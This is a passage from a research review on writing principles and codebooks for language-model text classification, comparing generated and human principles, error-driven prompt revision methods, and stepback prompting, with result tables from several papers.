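The paper's abstract overstates the results when it concludes that generated principles beat human ones on both datasets. With consolidation, the generated principles win on PC2 and lose on PC1 with both classifiers. With ranking, they win on both datasets with FLAN-UL2 and lose on both with FLAN-T5-XXL. Either way, they win two comparisons out of four. The discussion of the results cites consolidation for PC2 and ranking for PC1, and picking the better method for each dataset after seeing the scores favors the generated principles. The discussion also swaps the two classifiers' scores on PC1.

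The big win on PC2 is hard to interpret. Almost any addition to the prompt raised scores there by more than 12 points, even just asking the model to think step by step, so the plain prompt was probably unusually bad. The human principles should also have had an advantage, because the people who labelled the products presumably followed them. Perhaps the principles were too long for small models, or relied on background knowledge that only trained employees have. Nobody outside the company can check, because the data and the experts' principles are both private.

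Research on rubrics points the other way. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging writing, here for deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. *RubricBench* (2026) reports a test in which two people judged 100 pairs of answers. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by the model Gemini. When Gemini was the judge, its accuracy fell from 83% with the human rubrics to 54% with the generated ones, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Since people also did much worse with the generated rubrics, the problem must lie largely in the rubrics rather than in the model's ability to apply them.

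*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) gives a convincing explanation of why rubrics written by models work less well than those written by people. A model tends to describe what a good answer looks like (clear, complete, accurate), which fits any two decent answers, while a person writes down what separates them, such as whether a safety warning is present. On the same benchmark, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones.

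To close this gap, Sun and colleagues showed the model pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred, and had it name criteria that distinguish the two. They collected these criteria in a bank, trained a small program to weight them, and added new ones for pairs that the bank still got wrong or only narrowly right. For each new question, the program selects six criteria from the bank. This raised the score to 82.8%, although human rubrics still scored clearly higher on safety questions (92.5% against 83.8%). The method also required more than 36,000 pairs. Because it combines several changes, the result does not show how much of the gain came from the contrasting pairs alone.

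In their drafting prompt, Wei and colleagues request features that distinguish the categories, which avoids part of this problem. But they choose the examples at random, and most tweets are easy to classify. Principles that separate an obviously ironic tweet from a weather report may not help much with an ambiguous tweet. Pairs of similar texts with different labels would probably be better examples.

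### Testing principles before using them

None of the 36 drafts had to prove itself on labelled texts. The models that ranked them judged which ones seemed helpful, and Claude merged them on the same basis. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method for finding the principles behind people's preferences, has a proper test. Constitutional AI trains a model with the help of a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, went in the opposite direction and tried to recover a constitution from pairs of texts in which someone had marked the better one. In symbols, they look for

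$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here c is a constitution of at most n principles, p_o is the list of original choices, and p_M(c) is the list of choices that model M makes with c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two lists match.

The search has five steps. A model proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and records which text the principle favors, or that it does not apply. The last step drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or fail to improve the match with the original choices, and ranks the rest by the number of pairs they get right minus the number they get wrong. If "choose the shorter text"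 applies to 40 of 100 pairs and is right on 26, its score is 26 − 14 = 12. The last step would drop a principle about recipes that applies to only 6 of the 100 pairs, even if it is right on all 6.

Findeis and colleagues removed one step at a time to measure its contribution. Removing the test and the filter hurt performance most, especially when the annotations went against the model's own preferences, such as by favouring rude answers over polite ones. In those cases, the untested principles did no better than chance. This fits well with Liu and colleagues' finding that swapping the labels hardly changed what GPT-4o wrote. Examples in the prompt seem too weak to overcome a model's prior concept, while a test on labelled data can reject a principle however sensible it sounds. Liu and colleagues also found a smaller benefit from testing. Ranking hypotheses by their accuracy on labelled cases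 and having the model improve the best ones raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.4%, even when the model saw no examples.

With the test in place, the method can recover even reversed preferences. Findeis and colleagues took 65 pairs of chatbot answers and reversed every human choice. The recovered constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices on new pairs from 27% without a constitution to 66%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so good principles only help if the classifier can follow them.

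A constitution can reproduce people's choices without describing their reasons. Findeis and colleagues point out that several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. Some of their constitutions included a preference for wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably did not hold deliberately. They may have chosen longer answers because those answers were better in other ways.

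The principles also leave a lot open to interpretation. A follow-up paper, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), compared two ways of using the same constitution: giving a model the whole list to make one overall choice, or giving each principle one vote and taking the majority. The results matched on only 73% of pairs. A flat list doesn't specify what to do when "be brief" and "be thorough" conflict, so the outcome depends on how the model resolves it. Changing the model also changes some of the choices. When two different models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they chose the same text about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for one model run twice.

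Clearer principles reduce this somewhat. After Clifford and colleagues discarded weak candidates early and rewrote borderline ones, the model's decisions matched the majority vote on 78% of pairs. But the share of human choices that the model reproduced rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. In the method of Wei and colleagues, FLAN-T5-XXL may interpret principles differently from Claude, even if Claude interprets them correctly, and the only way to know is to test them with the model that will do the classifying.

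### Fresh principles for every text

One set of principles for a whole task has to be general. *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model write new principles for every input. A second model, the critic, comments on the principles and scores them from 1 to 5. The first model revises them until they score at least 4 or four rounds have passed. It then follows the principles to write its response, which the same critic checks.

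One test of generated principles used 30 Reddit posts by people in distress. The model had to help each writer see the situation differently, a task for which psychologists had already written principles. Llama 3.1 70B scored 7.77 out of 10 with a plain prompt, 8.17 with principles it generated and 8.53 with the psychologists' principles. The order was the same for the three other models. But the score measures how well a response follows the psychologists' principles, which gives those principles a strong advantage. On empathy, responses with generated principles scored higher for three of the four models.

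In a second test, Zhan and colleagues had models grade chatbot answers using a rubric written for each question, then compared the grades with human ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.38 for a generic instruction, 0.47 for generated rubrics and 0.55 for human-written rubrics. Human-written rubrics gave the highest correlation for all four models, and with Mixtral the generated rubrics did slightly worse than the generic instruction.

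The model also saw three human-written rubrics as samples when generating its own. Without them, correlations fell by 13% on average, and irrelevant samples were about as bad as none. So a few good human principles may be worth including even when a model writes the rest.

Writing new principles for each post makes sense for emotional support, where every post is different, but seems a poor choice for classification. Each text needs at least one call to draft principles and one to criticise them, so preparing principles for the 784 irony tweets would take at least 1,568 calls, compared with 37 for the whole task with consolidation. More importantly, a platform that writes new rules for every post can't promise to treat two similar posts alike, and its moderators have no fixed text to read or correct.

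### When there are many categories

Wei and colleagues tested at most four categories. They acknowledge that including principles for many more would make the prompt very long, and suggest writing principles for each category separately and retrieving only those for the few most likely categories.

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026) describes a method close to this and tests it on up to 351 categories from the catalogue of the Indian online shop Flipkart. A search program first finds the ten categories whose names and descriptions best match the product. Choosing among these ten is the hard part, because they tend to be similar. For example, the list may include both "Women's Western Wear" and "Women's Ethnic Wear", and the model needs to know how the shop distinguishes them.

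So Gupta and colleagues wrote rules for pairs of categories. The 351 categories form 61,425 pairs, far too many to cover, so they chose only those that the model often confused on training examples. For each misclassified product, a model identifies the signal that points to the right category. It then condenses these observations into one rule, much as Claude consolidated the drafts for irony. The prompt for a new product contains the candidate categories, others that the model tends to confuse with them, and the rules for telling them apart.

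Adding the easily confused categories put the correct category among the candidates for 98.1% of products, up from 86%, but the model also chose wrongly more often because it had more similar options. The rules made up for most of this, raising macro-F1 from 74.2 to 76.7. When Gupta and colleagues rearranged the same knowledge into one description per category, the score was only 74.8. This is some evidence against the suggestion to retrieve separate principles for each category, because a description of Western wear helps less than a sentence on how it differs from ethnic wear.

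The three researchers read 50 of the generated rules, looking for ones that were wrong, misleading or unhelpful, and on average accepted 87.3%. This is decent for machine-generated text, but it still leaves many bad rules in a large catalogue, and they recommend that experts approve the rules wherever mistakes would have serious consequences. The full method used about 12,300 labelled products, far more than a handful. With a tenth of them, around three per category, it still scored 70.2, compared with 65.5 for a prompt that only listed all 351 categories.

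## Revising principles after classification errors

The method of Wei and colleagues ends with a finished set of principles, which stays the same however many tweets the classifier then gets wrong. Those errors are informative, because they show where the principles leave a gap or where the model reads them differently from the annotators. Several methods use errors to revise the principles, mostly in the same loop:

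1. Classify a batch of labelled texts with the current principles.
2. Collect the errors.
3. Have a model explain what went wrong.
4. Have a model edit the principles in light of the explanation.
5. Score the edited version on other labelled texts, and keep it only if it beats the old one.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, write the last step as

$$p_{k+1} = \arg\max_{p\, \in\, \{p_k\} \cup S_k} \hat{R}(p)$$

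Here p_k is the current prompt, S_k is the set of edited versions, and R̂ is a prompt's average score on the labelled texts. The current prompt is one of the candidates, so the measured score never falls, but performance on new texts still can, because R̂ is an estimate from a limited number of texts. Researchers therefore usually divide their labelled texts into a training set for finding errors, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set used only once, at the end.

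### Editing one principle at a time

Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2024), in *Constitutional Experts*, applied this loop to prompts that list principles under each label. Their method needs two models, a scorer that classifies texts and a stronger optimizer that writes the edits. It works as follows:

1. **Cluster the training texts.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups the texts into two or three clusters. Each cluster gets its own set of principles, called an expert.
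2. **Start with three versions** of the principles for each cluster.
3. **Sample up to three errors** that the scorer makes with a version.
4. **Explain each error.** The optimizer writes down why the prediction was wrong.
5. **Propose two edits per error.** An edit adds, rewrites or deletes a single principle and leaves the others alone.
6. **Keep the best three versions**, judged by the scorer's results on validation texts.
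7. **Repeat** steps 3 to 6 for five rounds.
8. **Route new texts.** Each new text goes to the expert whose cluster centre is most similar to it.

Similarity in the last step is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. If **v** represents the new text and **c**ⱼ the centre of cluster j, the program picks the expert

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{c}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{c}_j \rVert}$$

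Keeping several versions in each round is called beam search. A round can produce up to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 new versions, and scoring all of them on every validation text would take a lot of computation. The method instead tries each version on a few texts, then runs most of the remaining tests on the versions that look promising. An edit may not fix the error that prompted it.

The principles for ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments labelled for hate speech, went through five versions:

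| Version | F1 | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | "True" if the comment is hateful, "False" if it is not |
| 2 | 0.79 | Adds threats of violence towards an entire group |
| 3 | 0.81 | Adds hate speech directed at an individual |
| 4 | 0.81 | Spells out "False": no hate speech and no threats of violence |
| 5 | 0.85 | Narrows "hateful" to hatred of a group for characteristics such as race, religion or sex |

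Petridis and colleagues describe every edit as a small improvement, but two of the four edits left F1 unchanged to two decimal places. A rule that kept only edits that raised F1 might have discarded versions 2 and 4, which is an argument for beam search. The largest gain came from specifying whom the hatred must target. The principle about individuals is circular because it defines hate speech as hate speech.

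Petridis and colleagues ran their main tests in January 2024 on two of Google's PaLM 2 models, with text-bison as the scorer and text-unicorn as the optimizer. Both are now long outdated. Besides ETHOS, the datasets were single messages (Parl-S) and conversations (Parl-M) written to slip past a toxicity filter, prompts that may violate OpenAI's content policies, political statements checked for truth (Liar), and Arabic tweets that may be sarcastic. The F1 scores were:

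| Method | Parl-S | Parl-M | OpenAI | ETHOS | Liar | Sarcasm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Few-shot, 8 examples | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| PromptBreeder | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| ProTeGi | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
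| Learned principles | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Learned principles, routed | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

ProTeGi also learns from errors but rewrites the prompt freely, and PromptBreeder evolves prompts by random variation and selection. The main result is a 10.9% improvement over the better of these two rival methods. This figure is an average of relative gains, and more than half of it comes from Parl-M. With routing, the learned principles also beat LoRA fine-tuning on four of the six datasets.

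The advantage shrank when the stronger text-unicorn also did the classifying. The mean rose to about 0.70 for zero-shot prompting and to 0.79 for learned principles, so the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.09. The stronger model could apparently already do much of what the principles had helped the weaker one do.

The case for routing is weak. Most of the clusters overlapped almost completely. Silhouette scores, which measure how clearly clusters separate on a scale from −1 to 1, were below 0.06 on every dataset except the Arabic tweets, where they were about 0.2. Routing raised the mean by about 0.015 with text-bison and slightly lowered it with text-unicorn.

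### The same loop with a newer model

Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, ran a similar loop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight classification datasets. Their method, ERGO, has the model classify 20 training texts at a time, then gives it both its errors and its correct answers. The model identifies which categories it confuses, writes rules to separate them, and rewrites the whole prompt, including the demonstrations. Cui and colleagues include the correct answers because a model given only errors tends to write rules that are too broad. After up to ten batches, ERGO keeps the prompt with the best validation score.

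On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type of answer, a single error led to a useful rule. Claude had put "What Japanese electronics company was named for a coastal city?" under "entities", but the correct label is "human beings", because the dataset counts organisations as groups of people. The resulting rule corrected more than 25 test questions. Few people would guess this convention from the category names, so it belongs in a codebook.

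Accuracy before and after revision, averaged over five runs, was:

| Dataset | Categories | Starting prompt (%) | Revised prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 2 | 63.4 | 87.7 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 71.9 | 90.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 2 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another) | 2 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
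| 20Newsgroups (topics) | 20 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| Yahoo (topics) | 10 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| MASSIVE (requests to an assistant) | 60 | 89.4 | 87.7 |

The average gain is 5.3 percentage points, but all of it comes from ETHOS and TREC. On the other six datasets, the gains and losses cancel out.

The gain on ETHOS may also overstate the benefit of revision. In one run, accuracy rose from 68% to 86.8% after a single round, when Claude wrote that hate speech requires both targeting people for their identity and dehumanising or threatening them. Two more rounds raised accuracy to 88.6% by adding that dismissing a condition in the abstract is not an attack on the people who have it, and that occupation and economic status are not protected characteristics. But the starting prompt only told the model to choose one of the labels, which in this dataset seem to be "True" and "False". If so, the prompt never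 mentioned hate speech, and much of the first jump came from telling the model what the task was. A prompt with 20 random labelled comments reached 85.6%.

Cui and colleagues attribute the uneven results to how the errors are distributed, since rules help when many errors have the same cause. On TREC, most errors involved the same two categories. On CLINC150, the errors were spread over many pairs of categories, but several pairs differed in whether the user wants to change something or only check it, so one rule covered those pairs. On 20Newsgroups, the errors had no common cause, and keyword-based rules misfired. For instance, a post about "scientific facts" may belong to a religious debate. Averaged over all eight datasets, ERGO only tied with 20 well-chosen demonstrations, at 85.6%.

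An ablation makes it harder to credit the written rules. Average accuracy was 86.2% when Claude could rewrite only the demonstrations and 85.4% when it could rewrite only the rules, a difference that could be due to chance. On TREC, however, accuracy was 5.5 points lower when Claude could rewrite only the demonstrations than when it could rewrite everything, which suggests that an unusual convention is easier to state in a rule than to show through examples.

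### Refining guidelines written for people

Many annotation projects already have detailed guidelines, which a model can revise instead of writing new ones. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) did this for three collections of biomedical abstracts in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*. Their model marks spans of text, such as the name of a disease, and gives each span a type, whereas the other tasks here involve labeling whole texts. A span counts as correct only if its boundaries and type exactly match the human annotation.

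In each round, the model annotates 10 documents with the current guidelines. A program groups the errors by predicted and correct type and picks the largest group. The model compares these errors with spans it got right and explains the difference. It then rewrites the explanation as a principle in a fixed format and adds it to the guidelines. The loop stops when F1 reaches 0.9. It also stops if a round brings no improvement, and the last change is then undone.

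One collection, NCBI Disease, has a type called DiseaseClass, for families of diseases and not single ones. GPT-5 missed seven of these in the first round, including "microcephaly", "mental retardation" and "short stature" in a phrase about a family with all three. It wrote this principle (slightly simplified):

- **IF** a phrase for a clinical condition is an item in a list of features,
- **THEN** mark it and every other item in the list as DiseaseClass,
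- **EXCEPT** when the phrase only modifies another noun, such as "gene", or names a general process.

Missed DiseaseClass spans fell from seven to one. Five spans of another type also became correct, although the new rule did not address that type.

For the final test, Kim and colleagues used 100 other documents from each collection. The F1 scores were:

| Collection | Model | No guidelines | Original guidelines | Refined guidelines |
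|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| BioRED | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| BioRED | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

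The original guidelines added 0.23 to 0.27 on NCBI Disease but only 0.05 to 0.08 on BC5CDR. A likely reason is that BC5CDR has just two types, chemicals and diseases, while NCBI Disease has four, and a model could hardly guess from their names how they differ. Similarly, in political event coding, definitions helped far more with fifteen categories than with two.

Refinement added only 0.01 to 0.03, except with GPT-5 on BioRED, where it added about 0.05. Four of the nine gains were statistically significant at the 5% level: all three of Gemini's, and GPT-5's on BioRED. Ten documents are very few to learn from, and the loop also used them to decide when to stop, so it had no separate validation set. Each round was cheap, though, costing about five cents with DeepSeek and up to two dollars with GPT-5.

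With the original guidelines in the prompt, models scored higher when they reasoned at length before answering. The gain ranged from 0.01 for Gemini on BioRED to 0.26 for DeepSeek on NCBI Disease. Kim and colleagues conclude that applying guidelines takes reasoning ability. But reasoning raised scores by about 0.06 on average without guidelines and 0.09 with them, so most of the benefit is probably not specific to following written rules. Three smaller models did poorly with or without guidelines, and Llama 3 8B fell from 0.10 with no guidelines to 0.07 with the original ones and 0.05 after refinement.

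### Learning principles from mistakes in reasoning

Much of the work on learning from errors concerns reasoning problems, where principles give advice on solving a problem rather than define boundaries between categories. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LEAP, which needs no more labelled examples than an ordinary few-shot prompt. For each of the three to six examples, the model generates 15 answers with some randomness, so that some are wrong. It compares each wrong answer with the correct one and writes a lesson, called a low-level principle. The model can also condense these lessons into about five high-level principles. Either set goes into the prompt with the original examples. The procedure takes about 34 model calls, but it does not test the principles before using them.

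GPT-4 gained 7.5 percentage points on DROP, a test of numerical reasoning about paragraphs, and 3.3 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Other models got worse. Gemini Pro fell from 28.3% to 23.7% on HotpotQA with the low-level principles and to 25.5% with the high-level ones. Zhang and colleagues judged Gemini Pro's principles correct but too closely tied to the examples they came from. On school mathematics, Llama-2-chat-70B fell from 52.5% to 50.6% or 47.0%, depending on the principles used. Principles written by GPT-4 did not help it either, which suggests that the model could not apply good principles.

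Zhang and colleagues also tested LEAP on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The main results cover 14 of these tasks and three models, and at least one of the two sets of principles beat the ordinary few-shot prompt in 37 of the 42 combinations of task and model. Counting a success when either set did better makes a high count more likely, and the 14 tasks were chosen because the differences there were the most meaningful. On eight of the other 13 tasks, both sets of principles lowered GPT-3.5's score.

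In one of the 14 tasks, which is similar to the irony example, the model has to pick the sarcastic statement out of two. GPT-3.5 wrote that sarcasm "often involves saying the opposite of what is meant", which it had surely already learned in training. Its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 70.6% with the low-level principles and fell to 66.5% with the high-level ones. Gemini Pro did worse with both.

*Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (RICP; Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of LEAP. LEAP's few examples produce only a few kinds of mistake, and every question gets the same advice. In RICP, a weaker student model answers a whole training set, and a stronger teacher model, GPT-4-Turbo, analyses its mistakes. For each mistake, the teacher names a general reason, such as overlooking details, and writes specific advice. A program clusters the mistakes by reason,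 and the teacher writes principles for the whole task from samples of each cluster. For each new question, the program also retrieves the most similar past mistakes and adds the advice written for them.

This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score over seven benchmarks from 61.1% to 63.6% when the prompt already had worked examples, and from 55.3% to 59.6% when it had only a request to reason step by step. Some of the gain may come from the teacher's greater knowledge. On a logic benchmark, collecting more mistakes did not keep raising the score. A few-shot prompt scored 48.2% with advice from a collection of 500 mistakes, 48.7% with 1,500 and 48.2% with 3,000.

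*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) sorts errors into categories and writes advice for selected ones, each with a correct and an incorrect example. With GPT-4.1-mini, this approach beat earlier methods on all but one benchmark. Stronger models may have less to gain. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models, and points out that rewording a prompt cannot supply knowledge a model lacks.

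### How revisions go wrong

A rule written for one error may fit only that error. If a classifier misses the irony in the tweet about the four-hour delay, a model might add the rule that praise of an airline is ironic. That rule corrects the tweet but mislabels sincere praise from satisfied passengers. *TextReg* (2026) calls this problem rule narrowing, in which the prompt accumulates rules that each help with a few training texts and do nothing, or do harm, elsewhere. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own method, which makes each edit in response to a single error with no record of earlier ones, and suggest working from groups of similar errors instead.

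*ESPO* (2026) first collects all the training errors and sorts them into three to seven patterns. By its calculation, a method that looks at three random errors per round would need about 15 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing every pattern, and would write redundant rules in the process. More careful error analysis can still overfit, though. Zhu and colleagues had a team of agents write code to diagnose errors in classifying financial terms. This gave the highest accuracy on the training texts, but a simpler method that only summarised the errors did slightly better on the test set (77.5% against 76.5%).

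Rules can also contradict each other. The best principles Petridis and colleagues found for classifying political statements assign "No" to one that is "true but misleading in the context it was made" and "Yes" to one that is "true but misleading in a different context". A model that sees only the statement has little chance of telling these apart. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) argues that each added rule makes conflicts more likely and brings less benefit, because the early rules have already fixed the common errors. Beyond some number of rules, accuracy levels off or drops. This is consistent with how quickly revision usually stops helping. The method of Petridis and colleagues peaked after three rounds on average, and in Cui and colleagues' tests one round (85.2%) was almost as good as ten (85.5%).

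Even a sound rule can make a model fail on texts it used to get right. After GPT-5 added its principle about lists of features, it marked "copper accumulation" as a disease in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation in the liver", although the exception for general processes arguably covers this case. On ETHOS, the rule that profanity alone is not hate speech made Claude miss some gendered slurs. In one LEAP task, choosing the funniest altered name of a film or band, the principles corrected 14 answers but made 38 correct ones wrong.

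An edit can fix some cases and break others without this showing in the total score, so some methods check for it directly. *STEVE* (2026) rejects an edit if it breaks cases that the prompt previously handled correctly. In its experiments, one round of edits based on errors improved accuracy, but many rounds on hard cases alone lowered it. ESPO looks for rules that cause false positives, then softens or removes them.

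When many versions are tested, the highest validation score can overstate that version's true accuracy. Suppose 18 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on 100 texts. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the highest would be about 87%. In practice the versions are tested on the same texts and mostly give the same answers, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still be large. Cui and colleagues found that DSPy, a popular program for optimising prompts, overestimated accuracy by up to 14 points because it scored candidates on only 35 texts.

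Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this effect on toxic comments. They grouped the comments by the identity mentioned and scored each prompt on its worst group. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 percentage points over the starting prompt. If none of the 36 had been better than the starting prompt, chance would still have given the best one an average gain of 2.7 points. Scores for the worst group are unusually noisy, and the chance gain is about a third as large with ordinary accuracy. Across the paper's three datasets, prompts produced four significant gains on the group that had been hardest for Gemma 3 12B. None of these gains carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, where two of the prompts did significant harm. Cui and colleagues found better transfer within one family of models, where prompts that Claude Sonnet refined worked as well for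 the smaller Claude Haiku as prompts that Haiku refined itself.

### Which errors deserve a new rule

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but sometimes it isn't. Cui and colleagues found 162 test texts, 4.6% of the total, on which three different methods gave the same "wrong" answer in every run. They read these texts and found that most were mislabeled and the rest were ambiguous. If such a text appears during training, the revision loop will produce a rule that justifies the mistake. Fang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to review disagreements by hand and correct faulty labels before changing the prompt.

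*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) sets out a procedure in which researchers revise a codebook only when classification errors point to a recurring defect in its written rules. The codebook on political violence in Pakistan had two such defects, an open-ended rule for the category "other" and an unclear boundary between "other" and "assassination". In three other cases, researchers document the problem and leave the text unchanged. The first is when the codebook already has a clear rule that the model failed to apply. The second is when similar texts have inconsistent labels, because a new rule would only reproduce the inconsistency. The third is when the codebook never settled the point at issue, because researchers must then decide what they want to measure, and a clarification can't do that for them.

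When there are no reliable labels, disagreement between models can show which rules need attention. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), six models annotate the same conversations, and another model proposes changes to a codebook entry based on the cases where they differ. Experts can then focus on the entries that cause the most disagreement. Like an error on a labelled text, a disagreement shows only that something is wrong, and someone still has to work out whether the rule, the model or the text is at fault.

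## Principles compared with zero-shot, chain-of-thought and stepback prompting

Writing good principles takes work, even when a model writes them, whereas "Let's think step by step" adds only five words to a prompt. Principles are worth writing only if they work better than such simple alternatives. The most similar alternative is stepback prompting, in which the model also answers with principles in its context but has to come up with them itself.

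### Stepback prompting on science questions

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Take a Step Back*, developed stepback prompting for questions whose details can distract a model from the principle it needs. One of their examples asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. The method has two steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The model first answers a more general question, in this case which principles of physics the problem involves. It should name the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, T temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant.
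2. **Reasoning.** The model applies the principle to the original question:

$$P' = \frac{nR(2T)}{8V} = \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{nRT}{V} = \frac{P}{4}$$

The pressure falls to a quarter of its original value. For factual questions, the abstraction step collects background instead. For example, the model first recalls Estella Leopold's whole education to work out which school she attended between August and November 1954.

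A demonstration in the prompt teaches the model the abstraction step by pairing a sample question with its principles. One such pair was enough, and adding more did not raise accuracy. The table shows accuracy (%) on high-school science questions from the exam collection MMLU, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Subject | Plain question | Chain-of-thought | Stepback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | Physics | 66.4 | 65.0 | 73.2 |
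| PaLM-2L | Chemistry | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4 | Physics | 69.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 | Chemistry | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Physics | 51.9 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Chemistry | 55.7 | 64.1 | 66.7 |

On physics questions, chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason) didn't improve the score of PaLM-2L, a Google model, while stepback prompting raised it by almost 7 points. GPT-4 gained 13.5 points from chain-of-thought prompting. Stepback prompting raised GPT-4's score above its chain-of-thought result by 1.6 points on physics and 0.3 on chemistry, which is hardly more than the variation between runs.

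The comparison also slightly favours stepback prompting, because its prompt included a demonstration and the chain-of-thought prompt did not. Adding one ordinary question and its answer, without any principles, raised GPT-4's score on physics from 69.4% to 78.4%. On chemistry, Llama 2 scored higher with one worked example of reasoning (68.1%) than with stepback prompting.

Zheng and colleagues examined the physics questions that PaLM-2L still got wrong with stepback prompting. More than 90% of the errors arose in the reasoning step, mostly through faulty logic or arithmetic, and only a small share came from wrong or incomplete principles. Stepback prompting corrected 20.5% of answers but turned 11.9% from right to wrong, apparently as shares of all the questions.

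In classification, the hard part is probably knowing the rule, whereas in physics it is the calculation. The ideal gas law is in every physics textbook, so a model can recall it on request. The rule that an announced protest counts as a threat is a convention of one codebook, so a model is unlikely to produce it when asked for general principles, though applying it takes only a step or two. If so, the source of the principles matters more in classification, and asking the model to supply its own should help less than it does in physics.

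### Five datasets and two classifiers

Wei and colleagues compared all these prompts on the same tasks: irony, four emotions, the sentiment of financial news (positive, negative or neutral), and the two private product datasets, PC1 and PC2. Both classifiers, FLAN-T5-XXL (2022) and FLAN-UL2 (2023), are old. The figures below are percentage-point gains in macro-F1 over zero-shot prompting, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The last column, which is not in the paper, leaves out PC2.

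| Classifier | Prompt | Irony | Emotions | Financial | PC1 | PC2 | Mean | Mean without PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Chain-of-thought | −9.31 | −14.23 | 1.51 | −1.56 | 17.25 | −1.27 | −5.90 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Stepback | −2.03 | 1.68 | −3.31 | 1.36 | 17.56 | 3.05 | −0.58 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Own principles | 2.62 | 8.13 | 3.40 | 1.40 | 12.89 | 5.69 | 3.89 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Random draft | 0.63 | 9.74 | 6.69 | 2.43 | 14.16 | 6.73 | 4.87 |
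| FLAN-T5-XXL | Ranking | 1.55 | 9.52 | 4.16 | 3.71 | 13.84 | 6.56 | 4.74 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Consolidation | 0.45 | 12.13 | 4.38 | 1.43 | 16.21 | 6.92 | 4.60 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Chain-of-thought | −6.87 | 0.41 | 0.96 | −0.58 | 13.46 | 1.48 | −1.52 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Stepback | 2.72 | 0.47 | 4.18 | 0.02 | 13.99 | 4.28 | 1.85 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Own principles | 4.57 | 0.02 | 3.42 | −0.20 | 13.03 | 4.17 | 1.95 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Random draft | 5.56 | 12.15 | 11.78 | −0.54 | 19.08 | 9.61 | 7.24 |
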